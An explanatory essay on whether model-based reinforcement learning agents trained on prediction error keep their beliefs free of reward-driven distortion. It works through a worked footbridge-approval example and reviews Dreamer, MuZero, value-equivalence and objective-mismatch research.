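# Whether predictive learning protects an agent's beliefs from its rewards

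## The parts of the agent and the question about them

Model-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building an agent that learns how its surroundings work and uses that knowledge to decide what to do. Such an agent learns from two signals. Prediction error is the difference between what the agent predicted and what it then observed. Reward is a signal that marks outcomes, or thoughts, as good or bad. In some designs prediction error alone corrects the agent's picture of the world, and reward alone trains the part that makes choices. Engineers have built programs that work roughly this way. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, holds that the human brain is another example, although he adds in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* that no published algorithm matches the brain exactly.

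The appeal of training an agent's beliefs by prediction rather than reward is that the agent should not come to believe something merely because the belief is pleasant. But reward still trains the agent's decisions about where to look, whom to ask, what to think about and how to act. The question is how well this separation protects the agent's beliefs when reward can influence them through those decisions.

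### An agent that wants a colleague's approval

Suppose an agent, which could be a person or a machine, has designed a footbridge and emailed the design to a colleague. The agent receives reward when it believes the colleague approves of the work, and negative reward when it believes she disapproves.

The agent's world model is the part that represents how things are and predicts what the agent will observe next. It includes the expectations that the colleague answers within a day and writes at length when a design interests her. The agent acquired these expectations through self-supervised predictive learning, in which a model is trained to predict its own incoming data and corrected using its prediction errors. Nobody labels the data, and reward plays no part in the correction. Byrnes gives the example of a person who expects a ball to bounce, then sees it hit the ground and stay there.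 Next time, the person will not expect that ball to bounce, however much they wanted a bouncy one.

A world model can't choose actions on its own. An agent also needs a way to rank its options, and that ranking starts with reward. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. In animals, the sources of reward include pain and eating when hungry. For the agent with the footbridge, the relevant source is approval.

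Reward often arrives late, however, and the agent has to choose now. It therefore needs a running estimate, learned from past reward, of how good or bad its current thought or plan is. That estimate is the thought's valence. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a thought with strongly negative valence tends to drop out, and the brain picks a replacement partly at random. A thought with positive valence stays, grows stronger, and if it contains a plan to move, the movement is likely to follow. He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things improve and otherwise tumbles off in a new direction. (His valence signal also carries some reward directly, as when pain makes a thought bad without any learning, so in the brain the line between reward and valence is less clean than in a textbook.)

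Valence belongs to a thought, and one action can be part of several thoughts. "Open her reply and see that she liked it" may have positive valence for the agent, while "open her reply and see what is wrong with the bridge" has negative valence, though both describe the same click. Valence also differs from pleasure. Someone who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater may not enjoy the climb, but the thought of getting the sweater motivates them enough to do it.

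The remaining part is the actor, which selects thoughts and actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually pair it with a critic, which learns to estimate the total reward still to come. In a machine, the critic's output serves much of the function of valence. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) presents DreamerV2, a program that consists of a world model, an actor and a critic.

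### The loop

These parts work in a cycle. The agent observes something, compares it with what the world model predicted, and uses the error to correct the model. The agent then evaluates some possible thoughts or plans, chooses one, and observes the result.

In one turn of the cycle, the footbridge agent's world model might predict a long, warm reply from the colleague, but the actual reply is "Thanks, got it." The error lowers the probability the model assigns to her having liked the design. Several thoughts now compete: asking her what she made of it, rereading her message for signs of warmth, or getting on with the next job. The agent follows the thought that has the highest valence. It will soon have more data about her opinion if it asks her, but not if it moves on.

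The method is "model-based" because the agent can try out a plan on its model before trying it in the world. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the procedure for machines. The agent collects records of observations, actions and rewards, trains the model to predict the next state from the present state and action, then uses the model to predict what would probably happen if it took a candidate action. An agent without a model has to learn the value of its actions directly from the results of trying them.

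Programs differ in when they do the imagining. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2 and the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), trains its actor on imagined sequences 16 steps long, with the critic estimating whatever reward lies beyond them. The actor's target is the return, the sum of future rewards with each step's delay shrinking a reward by a factor of 0.997:

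R = r₀ + 0.997 r₁ + 0.997² r₂ + …

In DreamerV3, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about three quarters of its full value. When the agent plays, though, it samples each move directly from the actor, without looking ahead. In Byrnes's picture of a person, by contrast, the valence of each thought determines, as the thought occurs, whether the thinking continues, so reward influences reasoning as well as outward behavior.

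### Belief, and what is easily mistaken for it

A belief here is a probability that the world model assigns to a state of the world, such as a 0.25 probability that the colleague approves.

There is a standard way to make this precise. An agent that has seen a long history of observations O and taken a series of actions A does not need to store all of it. It can keep a summary, the belief state B, provided that the summary predicts the future as well as the full history does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the condition as

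P(future O | past O, past A, policy) = P(future O | B, policy)

where the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. B may be an explicit list of probabilities over hidden states, or the internal activity of a neural network. The numbers mean nothing by themselves: one model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The content of a belief lies in the predictions it supports, and so the natural way to find out what an agent believes is to ask what would surprise it.

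An agent's assertions, hopes and imagined scenes resemble its beliefs but can differ from them. The agent may tell a friend that the colleague loved the bridge, to impress the friend, while expecting that she hated it. Hoping that she loved it requires only wanting this and not ruling it out. The agent may also use its world model to picture her praising the design at Monday's meeting without expecting this to happen. Byrnes makes a similar point about feelings. When someone imagines an insult and says "I would be so incredibly angry", their pulse and fists usually show only mild annoyance.

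The agent also prefers approval to its absence, however likely approval is. The philosophers Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum count reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory among the frameworks that distinguish beliefs from desires. They think predictive processing, a group of theories in which an agent navigates the world by making inferences that minimize prediction error, faces a dilemma between positing few kinds of mental state and explaining agency completely. Reinforcement learning is less economical because it uses one quantity for how likely approval is and another for how good it would be.

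These distinctions matter because experimenters rarely observe the probabilities in people's heads, only their answers, ratings, bets and choices. For example, a researcher may ask how beneficial food preservatives are to society, wanting a factual estimate. *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* suggests that some people answer such a question as if it asked whether preservatives are good or bad, all things considered. If they do, the researcher records a preference as a belief.

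### What counts as distortion

A belief is distorted, in the sense that matters here, when it departs from what the agent's evidence supports and reward sets the direction of the departure. Some made-up numbers help. Say the agent began with even odds that the colleague would approve, and that it knows from experience that she sends a curt reply to 20% of the designs she likes and to 60% of those she dislikes. After a curt reply, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

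P(approves | curt) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

If the world model instead gives 0.6 because approval brings reward, the belief is distorted. This is wishful thinking, which means holding a belief more strongly than the evidence warrants because it would be good if true. Motivated reasoning is a process in which the course of the reasoning depends on which conclusion the reasoner wants, and it does not always end in a distorted belief.

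Many mistakes fall outside the definition. The colleague may have loved the bridge and been running for a train. The agent's 0.25 is then a poor guide to her opinion, but the evidence supported it, and the agent was unlucky. Or an earlier job with a hostile manager may have taught the agent to read every short email as an insult. That is a bias, but reward did not necessarily set its direction. Wanting her approval very badly is also not a distortion, as long as the number stays at 0.25.

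Which direction counts as bending beliefs toward reward depends on the agent's own reward, which an onlooker can misjudge. Byrnes mentions small children who pretend they can't do something they can easily do, because an adult has told them to do it without help. These children want to fail, so a child who talked itself into really doubting its abilities would be bending its beliefs toward reward, even though most people wouldn't find it pleasant to believe they were incompetent.

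A harder case arises when reward has affected which evidence the agent holds. Suppose the agent never opens the reply, because it fears what is in it, and stays at 0.5. Reward explains why the agent has so little evidence, but 0.5 fits the evidence it has, so the agent is ignorant rather than deluded. Now suppose the agent asks three people who always praise its work, hears praise from all three, and moves to 0.9 as though it had polled the office at random. This is selection neglect, which means treating evidence as a fair sample when someone chose or filtered it. Properly understood, the evidence includes how the agent got it, and on that reading 0.9 is far too high. If reward led the agent to pick those three people, the belief is distorted, even if every step of prediction and correction followed the rules.

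### The direct route and the indirect routes

Reward could affect the agent's beliefs directly or indirectly. In the direct case, reward changes the world model's parameters through the training rule. Each time the agent was rewarded for believing that the colleague approved, the rule would strengthen whatever in the model had produced that belief, and the probability the agent assigned to her approval would rise without any new message from her. In the indirect case, the training rule remains purely predictive, but reward changes which data, thoughts or situations the model learns from.

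A thought experiment can distinguish direct from indirect effects of reward on an agent's world model. Two copies of the agent are forced through identical observations, thoughts and actions, but they receive different rewards that neither can observe. If their world models diverge, reward affects the models directly. If the models stay the same under those conditions but diverge once each copy makes its own choices, reward affects them indirectly, through those choices.

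The condition that neither copy can observe its reward is needed because an agent may learn facts about reward as it learns facts about anything else. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common arrangement in which the learned model estimates both the reward function and how states follow one another. For a model that predicts "praise from her will feel good", reward is another thing to predict accurately. The direct route exists only when the rule adjusts beliefs to obtain more reward.

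There are four indirect routes, and the footbridge agent could take any of them.

- Attention. The colleague's email contains a kind word and a doubtful one, and the agent dwells on the kind word.
- Information seeking. The agent decides whether to open the reply, and whether to ask the colleague or somebody friendlier.
- Choice of what to think about. With no new data coming in, the agent works hard on the theory that she was busy and gives up early on the theory that the bridge is ugly.
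- Choice of action. The agent stops sending her designs, or sends only safe ones, and so never ends up in a situation where a mistaken view of her opinion would cost it anything.

The last of these overlaps with information seeking, since every action affects what the agent sees next. But someone who seeks or avoids information chooses an observation for what it might reveal, while someone who takes a safe job may not be thinking about information at all and loses the correction as a side effect.

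### Why approval makes the question pressing

False beliefs do little to increase many kinds of reward. An agent rewarded by sugar on its tongue gains little by falsely believing that the cupboard is full. Expecting food may motivate the agent to go to the cupboard, but it will get no sugar from an empty one.

Approval differs from taste because no sense organ detects another person's opinion directly. The agent has to infer it from cues such as an email, a face, or a pause before an answer. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of the shame a researcher feels after a blunder in front of a scientist they admire. The innate circuits that issue the negative reward contain no concept of a scientist or of admiration, so they depend on concepts that the world model has learned. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes calls the signal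 behind such feelings "Approval Reward" and holds that merely imagining what the other person would think can trigger it.

So the footbridge agent's reward depends partly on its own estimate of the colleague's opinion. It can get more reward by building a better bridge, which might change her mind. It could also get more if its estimate rose while her opinion stayed the same.

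## What training on prediction error alone guarantees

If the footbridge agent's world model learns only from prediction errors, the training rule never raises the model's estimate of the colleague's opinion just because a higher estimate would bring more reward. Byrnes argues for this roughly as follows.

1. The world model changes in response to its prediction errors, in whatever direction would have made them smaller.
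2. Those errors depend on what the agent observes, and wanting to observe something doesn't make it appear.
3. Reward plays no part in the correction.
4. Beliefs therefore move toward agreement with the agent's observations, which need not be the direction that brings more reward.

In Byrnes's example, someone who looks once in an empty wallet believes it is empty, however much they wanted the money. If people believed things because they would be nice, someone might spend all day opening their wallet, expecting each time to find it full of cash. Byrnes takes the fact that nobody does this as a sign that the brain has effective but imperfect defenses against wishful thinking. He finds the weakness in the second step, because people's wants affect their choices and therefore what they observe.

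### The lion and the bitcoin price

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks what would happen if reward trained perception. Someone travels to a region full of lions and gets mauled. Learning from reward should make them less likely to plan that trip again, which is useful. But if the same rule trained their visual cortex, fear would follow each time it recognized a lion, so it would learn to stop recognizing lions, and a lion would then kill them. Alexander concludes that the parts of the brain that work out what is there can't learn from pleasure and pain the way the parts that choose behavior do. He admits that the line is fuzzy, because turning one's head to check a yellowish blob is a behavior whose whole purpose is to find something out.

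Several readers objected, and Alexander collected their replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that being eaten is much worse than being frightened, so a visual system that learned to maximize total reward over time would learn to see lions. One reader added that an agent can choose best when it has an accurate Bayesian estimate of its situation, so reward could in principle train accurate vision.

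This is a good objection when a misperception soon causes harm. Alexander answers with the case of an investor who checks the price of bitcoin every day but never sells. A green upward arrow feels good, a red downward one feels bad, and misreading the arrow never leads to a loss. If reward trained vision, the investor should start seeing green arrows on red days, but people don't. Alexander allows that reward might instead train vision only at the level of broad principles, so that a change large enough to flip the arrow would damage the rest of the investor's sight. The example shows that something protects perception from reward, but not that the protection comes from a separate training signal.

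Byrnes had a similar exchange under an earlier post, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* A commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Atari-playing agent learned to interpret the screen from the game score, with the reward signal adjusting the whole network, and that it worked well. Byrnes replied that reward-trained beliefs go wrong only when the reward depends partly on the world model's output and the world model is learning to maximize that same reward. An Atari score comes from the game, so the agent can't raise it by misreading the screen. A report card full of top grades, by contrast, is rewarding only once the reader's brain has interpreted it. If reward also trained the part of the brain that does the interpreting, that part could learn to see top grades on any card. The same applies to the footbridge agent reading the colleague's email.

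Byrnes also pointed out that an Atari agent whose delusion leads it into the snake pit can start a new game and learn from the fall, whereas an animal learning within its own lifetime can fall only once. The commenter thought that rewards computed inside the brain would still work if they were reasonable approximations of the ideal ones. But whether they would be is the point in dispute, since an internal reward stays accurate only if the model used to compute it does.

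### The two losses

The same point can be made with the formulas that engineers use. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter. In simplified form, with φ for the parameters of the world model and θ for those of the actor, the two losses are

World model: L(φ) = − Σ ln p_φ(next observation | history, action)

Actor: L(θ) = − Σ (R − v) ln π_θ(action | state)

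The world model's loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened next. In the actor's loss, R is the return, v is the critic's estimate of it, and π_θ is the probability the actor gave to the action it took. Training makes that action more likely if the return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower.

The gradient of the first loss is

∇L(φ) = − Σ ∇ ln p_φ(next observation | history, action)

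and R doesn't appear in it. Someone could multiply every reward by ten, or swap the rewards with the punishments, and the same data would still change the world model in exactly the same way.

In a one-parameter model, an agent predicts whether a colleague will approve a design. The agent's probability that she approves is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the parameter, and y is 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. The derivative of the prediction loss with respect to w is p − y. If she approves one design in five, the average derivative is p − 0.2, so training settles at p = 0.2, where the average derivative is zero.

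Suppose we instead train the belief on reward, with a reward of 5 for approval and 1 for disapproval. (Disapproval had a negative reward before, but a formula below only works with positive rewards.) The agent's expected reward is 1 + 4p, and its derivative with respect to w is 4p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The derivative doesn't include y, so training would push the belief up toward certainty whatever the colleague emailed.

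In practice, the world model in DreamerV3 also predicts reward, so its loss includes the term − ln p_φ(reward | state). This term favors accurate predictions whether the reward is high or low, but it does give reward some influence on which features of the world the model learns to represent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports an experiment in which the program learned its representations either without the gradients from predicting reward and value or without those from reconstructing its inputs. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

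That result suggests a reason to train on prediction even if the designer isn't worried about wishful thinking. Byrnes compares reward and prediction error to a teacher's comments on an essay. A reward signal is like "Bad essay", while a prediction error is like "Bad essay, try shorter paragraphs", which also tells the student what to change.

### How the Dreamer programs keep the model fixed

DreamerV2 repeats three steps. It trains its world model on recorded experience, trains the actor and critic on sequences that the model imagines, and then plays with the new actor to collect more experience. The world model stays fixed during the second step, so the gradients of the actor and critic do not affect the model's representations, as stated in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*.

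The program still uses the world model in that step. For tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, it calculates how a small change in an action would change the predicted states and, through them, the predicted return. The calculation runs through the world model, but the program uses the result to change only the actor, which learns which actions have a high predicted return.

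Dreamer 4, the latest version, has a very different architecture but mostly keeps the separation. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes three phases of training. In the first, a large transformer network learns to predict video of people playing Minecraft. In the second, it also learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for a set of tasks, while continuing to learn from video. In the third, the program practices in imagination with the transformer frozen, and reinforcement learning updates only two small output networks, one for the policy and one for the value estimate.

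The second phase needs a precaution because the agent now receives a description of its task, such as getting a diamond. Hafner and colleagues arranged the network so that the parts that choose actions can read the parts that predict the world, but not the other way round. The model's predictions can therefore depend on what the agent does, but not directly on what it is trying to achieve. Without this restriction, a model trained on many examples of players finding diamonds might have learned to predict diamonds whenever the agent was looking for them.

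Dreamer 4 also closes one of the indirect routes during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play without acting in the game, so its own choices could not affect its data. The human players' choices did, however, and so did the way Hafner and colleagues selected training sequences. To give the agent enough examples of success, they drew half the sequences at random from the recordings and half from those in which a player accomplished a task. They trained the model's predictions of the world only on the random half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

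A model trained only on prediction error can still become too optimistic if someone selects its training data by outcome. Suppose players who try to jump a pool of lava make it one time in five. A model trained on random clips of these attempts learns a success probability of 0.2. If half of the clips are random and the other half all show successful jumps, the model learns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which is three times the true rate. The loss contains no reward in either case, and the model predicts its training data correctly in both.

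### One objective for model and policy

Some researchers have given up the separation on purpose. A world model can be accurate on the whole and still lead to bad decisions, if its few errors fall in the situations that matter most. The field calls this objective mismatch: the model learns to be accurate, but the agent needs it to be useful. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, dealt with the mismatch by training the model and the policy on the same objective. When there is only one step to predict, the model's part of that objective is the average, over the outcomes the model generates, of

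ln R + ln(p / q)

where R is the reward for an outcome, p is its true probability and q is the probability the model gives it. The first term favors a model that generates well-paid outcomes. The second penalizes the model for generating an outcome more often than it really happens. The model that does best on balance is

q*(τ) ∝ p(τ) R(τ)

where τ is a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is its return. Each possible future gets its true probability multiplied by what it pays, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. This is a reward-tilted belief.

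For the footbridge agent, approval has a true probability of 0.2 and pays 5, and disapproval has a probability of 0.8 and pays 1. The best model under this objective gives approval a probability of

(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 1 / 1.8 ≈ 0.56

The accurate belief, 0.2, scores 0.32 on the objective, and the tilted belief scores 0.59. An agent trained this way would therefore come to believe that approval is more likely than not, without having received any evidence for it.

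The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with reward in the place of evidence. The agent's belief moves as if it had read an email five times as likely to come from a colleague who approved as from one who didn't. Outcomes that are certain or impossible stay that way, so rewards shift the agent's beliefs only about outcomes it is unsure of. The shift depends on the ratio of the rewards rather than their difference. If approval paid 105 and disapproval 101, approval would still pay 4 more, but the agent's belief would rise only to about 0.21.

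Eysenbach and colleagues saw the tilt when they tested the method on a grid where random noise moved the agent into neighboring squares, with every direction equally likely. The model learned to predict that the noise would push the agent toward the goal. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide toward the gripper before the gripper touched it.

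They suggest that this optimism helps an agent explore, and they did not regard it as a malfunction. On the grid, the agent learned faster than one with a perfect model. Their full method also keeps the optimism from inflating the agent's estimate of its own performance by subtracting the penalty for unrealistic predictions when it scores a plan. In the footbridge example, someone who took the tilted belief at face value would expect an average reward of 3.2, when the true average is 1.8. With the penalty included, the tilted belief's score is 0.59, which is the logarithm of 1.8, so the agent's estimate is correct. A tilted model can therefore help an agent learn what to do, but it is still unreliable for predicting whether the colleague will approve.

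The same optimism can arise unintentionally. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews an approach that treats choosing actions as inference. In this approach, the probability that a step is optimal rises exponentially with its reward. The agent assumes that all its steps will be optimal, then infers which actions it must have taken. This works well when the results of actions are certain, but when they depend partly on chance, assuming success changes the agent's beliefs about its luck as well as its actions.

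The error appears in how the agent values an action. In the formulas below, r is the immediate reward and V is the value of the next state. The inference gives the first formula, but the agent should use the second.

Q = r + ln E[exp(V)]

Q = r + E[V]

Suppose that submitting the footbridge leads to approval, a state worth 5, with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a state worth 1, with no immediate reward. The correct value is 1.8. The first formula gives 3.46, so the agent would turn down a guaranteed 3 in order to submit the footbridge. In effect, it treats approval as 93% likely.

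Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with even a little of that control would reasonably use it to remove the unlikely disasters from its risky plans. Levine fixes this by freezing the dynamics, so that inference can change the policy but must keep the true starting state and the true probabilities of each action's results. The agent then goes back to averaging over outcomes in the ordinary way, and the submission is worth 1.8 again. Dreamer gets a similar effect by freezing its world model while it trains its actor, so reward can change what the agent does but not what it expects to happen as a result.

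### When the agent chooses its own evidence

A fixed world model protects the footbridge agent from the tilt, but the agent still decides whom to ask about the bridge. A theorem of probability gives it some protection here too. Before an ideal Bayesian looks at new evidence, the average of the beliefs it might end up with, each weighted by its probability, equals the belief it already has. For a hypothesis H and possible pieces of evidence e,

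Σ P(e) P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

An agent that expected to be more confident tomorrow would have a reason to be more confident today. The equation holds no matter which source the agent picks or why, as long as the agent accounts for how the source behaves. It also holds if the agent decides after each answer whether to ask again.

Suppose the agent takes its design to a flatterer who always praises good work and also praises bad work 80% of the time. Half of the agent's designs are good, so it begins at 0.5. It will hear praise with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it does, Bayes' rule gives

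P(good | praise) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

(The match with the earlier 0.56 is a coincidence.) In the rare case that the flatterer criticizes the design, it must be bad, so the belief drops to 0. Praise is weak evidence, raising the belief only from 0.5 to 0.56. The average belief after asking is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, exactly where the agent began.

The agent can still influence how its belief might change by choosing which critic to consult. A completely frank critic would move its belief to 1 half the time and to 0 half the time, so the average would again be 0.5. If the agent's reward were proportional to its belief, it would gain nothing by preferring the flatterer. But if it were rewarded whenever it thought the design was probably good, it would be rewarded nine times in ten with the flatterer and only five times in ten with the frank critic. So reward can give even an ideal reasoner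 a motive to seek out flattery. The flattery won't deceive it, though, because 56% of the designs it gives a 0.56 probability of being good really are good.

Now take a listener who treats the flatterer as an ordinary judge, right 80% of the time about good and bad work alike. Praise moves this listener from 0.5 to 0.8, and criticism moves them to 0.2. But the praise still comes 90% of the time, so their average belief after asking is

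0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

On average the listener gains 24 percentage points of confidence just by asking. This error is selection neglect, and it grows quickly as the listener asks more flatterers. Suppose the design is bad and the listener asks three such flatterers, who answer independently. About 51% of the time, all three will praise it, and the listener will then be 98% sure that it is good. An ideal Bayesian with the same answers would be only 66% sure.

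### What the protections depend on

A world model is protected from reward-tilted training only if it has its own loss and no other loss changes its parameters. This restriction can sacrifice some performance. Hafner and colleagues mention that updating the whole transformer during Dreamer 4's imagined practice brings a small improvement, though it takes more computation. The prediction losses must then also be applied throughout, so that the transformer keeps working as a world model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that in language models the policy and the world model are the same model, so there is no separate world model to freeze.

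Keeping the prediction loss alongside a reward loss limits the tilt but doesn't remove it. In the one-parameter example, the prediction loss pulls the belief toward 0.2 and the reward loss pulls it toward 1. If the reward loss has a tenth of the prediction loss's weight, the belief settles at about 0.28.

A separate loss also can't make a model accurate if the model lacks data or capacity. Hafner and colleagues had people try to carry out 16 tasks inside several models of Minecraft. They succeeded at 14 in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis, where large structures would appear after the player had placed a few blocks. Oasis had not learned how the game works, which explains the error without reference to anyone's wishes.

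When a model has errors, an actor that maximizes reward will tend to find the ones that raise its predicted reward. Eysenbach and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with walls, using a model that had to make the same prediction for every square in a three-by-three block. Near a wall, the model averaged blocked and open squares, so it predicted some chance of walking through the wall. Without the penalty for unrealistic predictions, the agent tried to do so and never reached the goal. In the puck task, the real physics was deterministic, so in theory there was no uncertainty for reward to bias. But the network was too limited to learn the physics exactly, and the optimism came from its remaining errors.

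Finally, the model must allow for how its evidence was selected. An agent can choose what to look at without spoiling its predictions, as long as it chooses using only what it already knows. The model learns what happens given the history and the action taken, and those probabilities stay the same however often the agent takes the action, although it will learn little about actions the agent avoids. Selection spoils the predictions when it depends on the content of the evidence and the model has no record of it, as with the lava clips or a flatterer who withholds criticism.

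Prediction error may not reveal the flatterer either. The naive listener expects praise half the time but hears it 90% of the time, so their model has to change. They could correctly learn that half the designs are good and the source is lenient, or wrongly conclude that all the designs are good and the source judges them correctly 90% of the time. Both explanations predict praise 90% of the time, so training on the flatterer's answers alone does not favor the true one. To tell them apart, the listener needs an observation that depends on the quality of the work, such as whether anyone builds the bridge.

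## Artificial systems in which reward reaches the predictor

When reward enters a world model's training, it may only affect which facts the model learns well, or it may also bias the model's estimates toward rewarded outcomes. The first effect can leave an agent ignorant of the color of a colleague's office door because no reward depended on it. The second can distort the agent's beliefs, for example by making it overestimate the colleague's approval because approval is rewarded. Existing systems range from nearly complete separation of reward and prediction to none, but the amount of reward that enters training matters less than how the training rule uses it.

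### Accuracy in the wrong places

Engineers first let reward influence the predictor because strict separation can reduce performance, through the objective mismatch described earlier. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem partly to the agent's data. Model-based reinforcement learning descends from an older engineering practice in which training a model without regard to the task did little harm, because engineers collected enough data to cover every situation, and a model that is accurate everywhere can serve any purpose. A learning agent collects most of its data while pursuing its goal, so its model is accurate in some situations and inaccurate in others.

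Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that better predicted recordings of expert performance also tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear relationship on data spread across the whole range of states. They then took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. Plans made with the original and altered models looked much alike except at one moment, when a small nudge changed the outcome.

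A partial remedy is to give each training example less weight the farther it lies from an expert's path. With small datasets, this improved the agent's performance. It requires knowing the expert's path in advance, though, and that path is often what the agent is trying to find. The weighting lets the task influence the model without biasing it toward predicting success, because a failure near the path counts as much as a success there. Choosing examples by where they begin is much safer than choosing them by how they end, which is why the lava clips in the earlier example did damage.

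### Models that only have to get the value right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea further. If a planner uses its model only to work out how good its options are, then two models that always give it the same answers are interchangeable. The calculation that the planner repeats is the Bellman update,

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

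where the policy π supplies the action a, the model supplies the next state s′, the function v gives each state a value, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this update comes out the same under both for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose the colleague might love the footbridge, find it acceptable or dislike it, and that these states are worth 5, 3 and 1. The true probabilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so the expected value is 1.8. A model with probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 also gives 1.8. It is wrong about all three outcomes, but the errors make no difference to a planner that uses only these values. The reward-tilted belief from the previous section, which put approval at 0.56, gives an expected value of about 3.2, so it isn't value equivalent. A value-equivalent model can be wrong in many ways,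 but it can't overestimate the expected values it has to match.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the accurate model always meets the condition, whichever policies and functions are in the set. As the set grows, the condition rules out more of the inaccurate models, until only the accurate one is left. In the example, suppose the agent later gets a reward only if the colleague loves the bridge. The accurate model now gives 0.2 and the other gives 0, so they are no longer equivalent. An agent that learns only values can use a simpler model, but it loses the detail it would need if its goals changed. Grimm and colleagues also proved that when a model's capacity is limited, training it to predict what happens can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available.

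MuZero, the game-playing program mentioned earlier, is the best-known example. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain, one part of its network turns the observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third part reads a value and a set of promising moves from each hidden state. The program imagines several moves ahead in this way, and its loss adds up the errors at each step k:

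l = Σₖ [ l_reward(u, r) + l_value(z, v) + l_policy(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here r, v and p are the program's predictions of the reward, the value and the choice of move. Their targets are the observed reward u, the return z, and the move probabilities π produced by a search through possible continuations. The last term discourages large parameters. No term refers to the board or the screen, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw either, or correspond to the true state of the game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program with the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi.

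Reward affects every part of MuZero's model, but only as something the model is trained to predict. When MuZero loses a game, training lowers its estimates for the positions that led to the loss, and it isn't rewarded for making high estimates. This separation is slightly weaker in Atari games, where the target z combines several steps of real reward with MuZero's own estimate of what follows. An error in that estimate can therefore sustain itself for a while, though real rewards keep entering the calculation. A clearer drawback is that MuZero depends on reward to learn anything. In a game where the reward was always zero, almost nothing in its training would lead it to represent the board.

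The theory also assumes that training finds a value-equivalent model, which it may not. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, showed that the usual losses of this family, including MuZero's, don't always recover the correct model and value function. For example, suppose the colleague approves with probability 0.2, and that approval is worth 5 and disapproval 1. The model samples an outcome, and the loss is the squared difference between its value and the real outcome's value. An accurate model has an average loss of 5.12, because its samples vary independently of what really happens. A model that always predicts an in-between state worth 1.8 has an average loss of only 2.56. Training would therefore favor a model that always predicts a lukewarm opinion, which the colleague never holds. The training rule causes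 this false belief, but the expected value is still correct and the error isn't biased toward the more rewarding outcome.

### Training signals in recent world models

Later work has made it less clear that a model should learn mainly by reconstructing its inputs, as the DreamerV3 experiment described earlier suggested. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) blocked the gradients from reconstruction in DreamerV3 and had the model learn from rewards, values, whether the episode continued, and which action the agent had just taken. Predicting the action helps most when rewards are rare, since rewards and values then provide little to learn from. They also replaced the backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with unrelated videos to see which details the models captured. DreamerV3 modeled the videos and sometimes missed details that the task required, while MuDreamer learned to pick out what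 was relevant, so losing the other detail helped in this case.

Training signals other than reward can also replace reconstruction. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) trained a version of Dreamer to predict its own next internal representation instead of the next image, and it matched the original on Crafter, a survival game. The model in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses no reward labels and learns instead to infer which action led from one observation to the next. The paper contrasts this with TD-MPC, a line of programs whose representations learn from reward and value as well as from predicting later internal states. *FlowMPC* (2026) describes a similar design for controlling robots. In one version, the losses for reward, value and imitation of recorded actions all shape a shared representation. The other version receives the state directly, so those losses have no representation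 to change.

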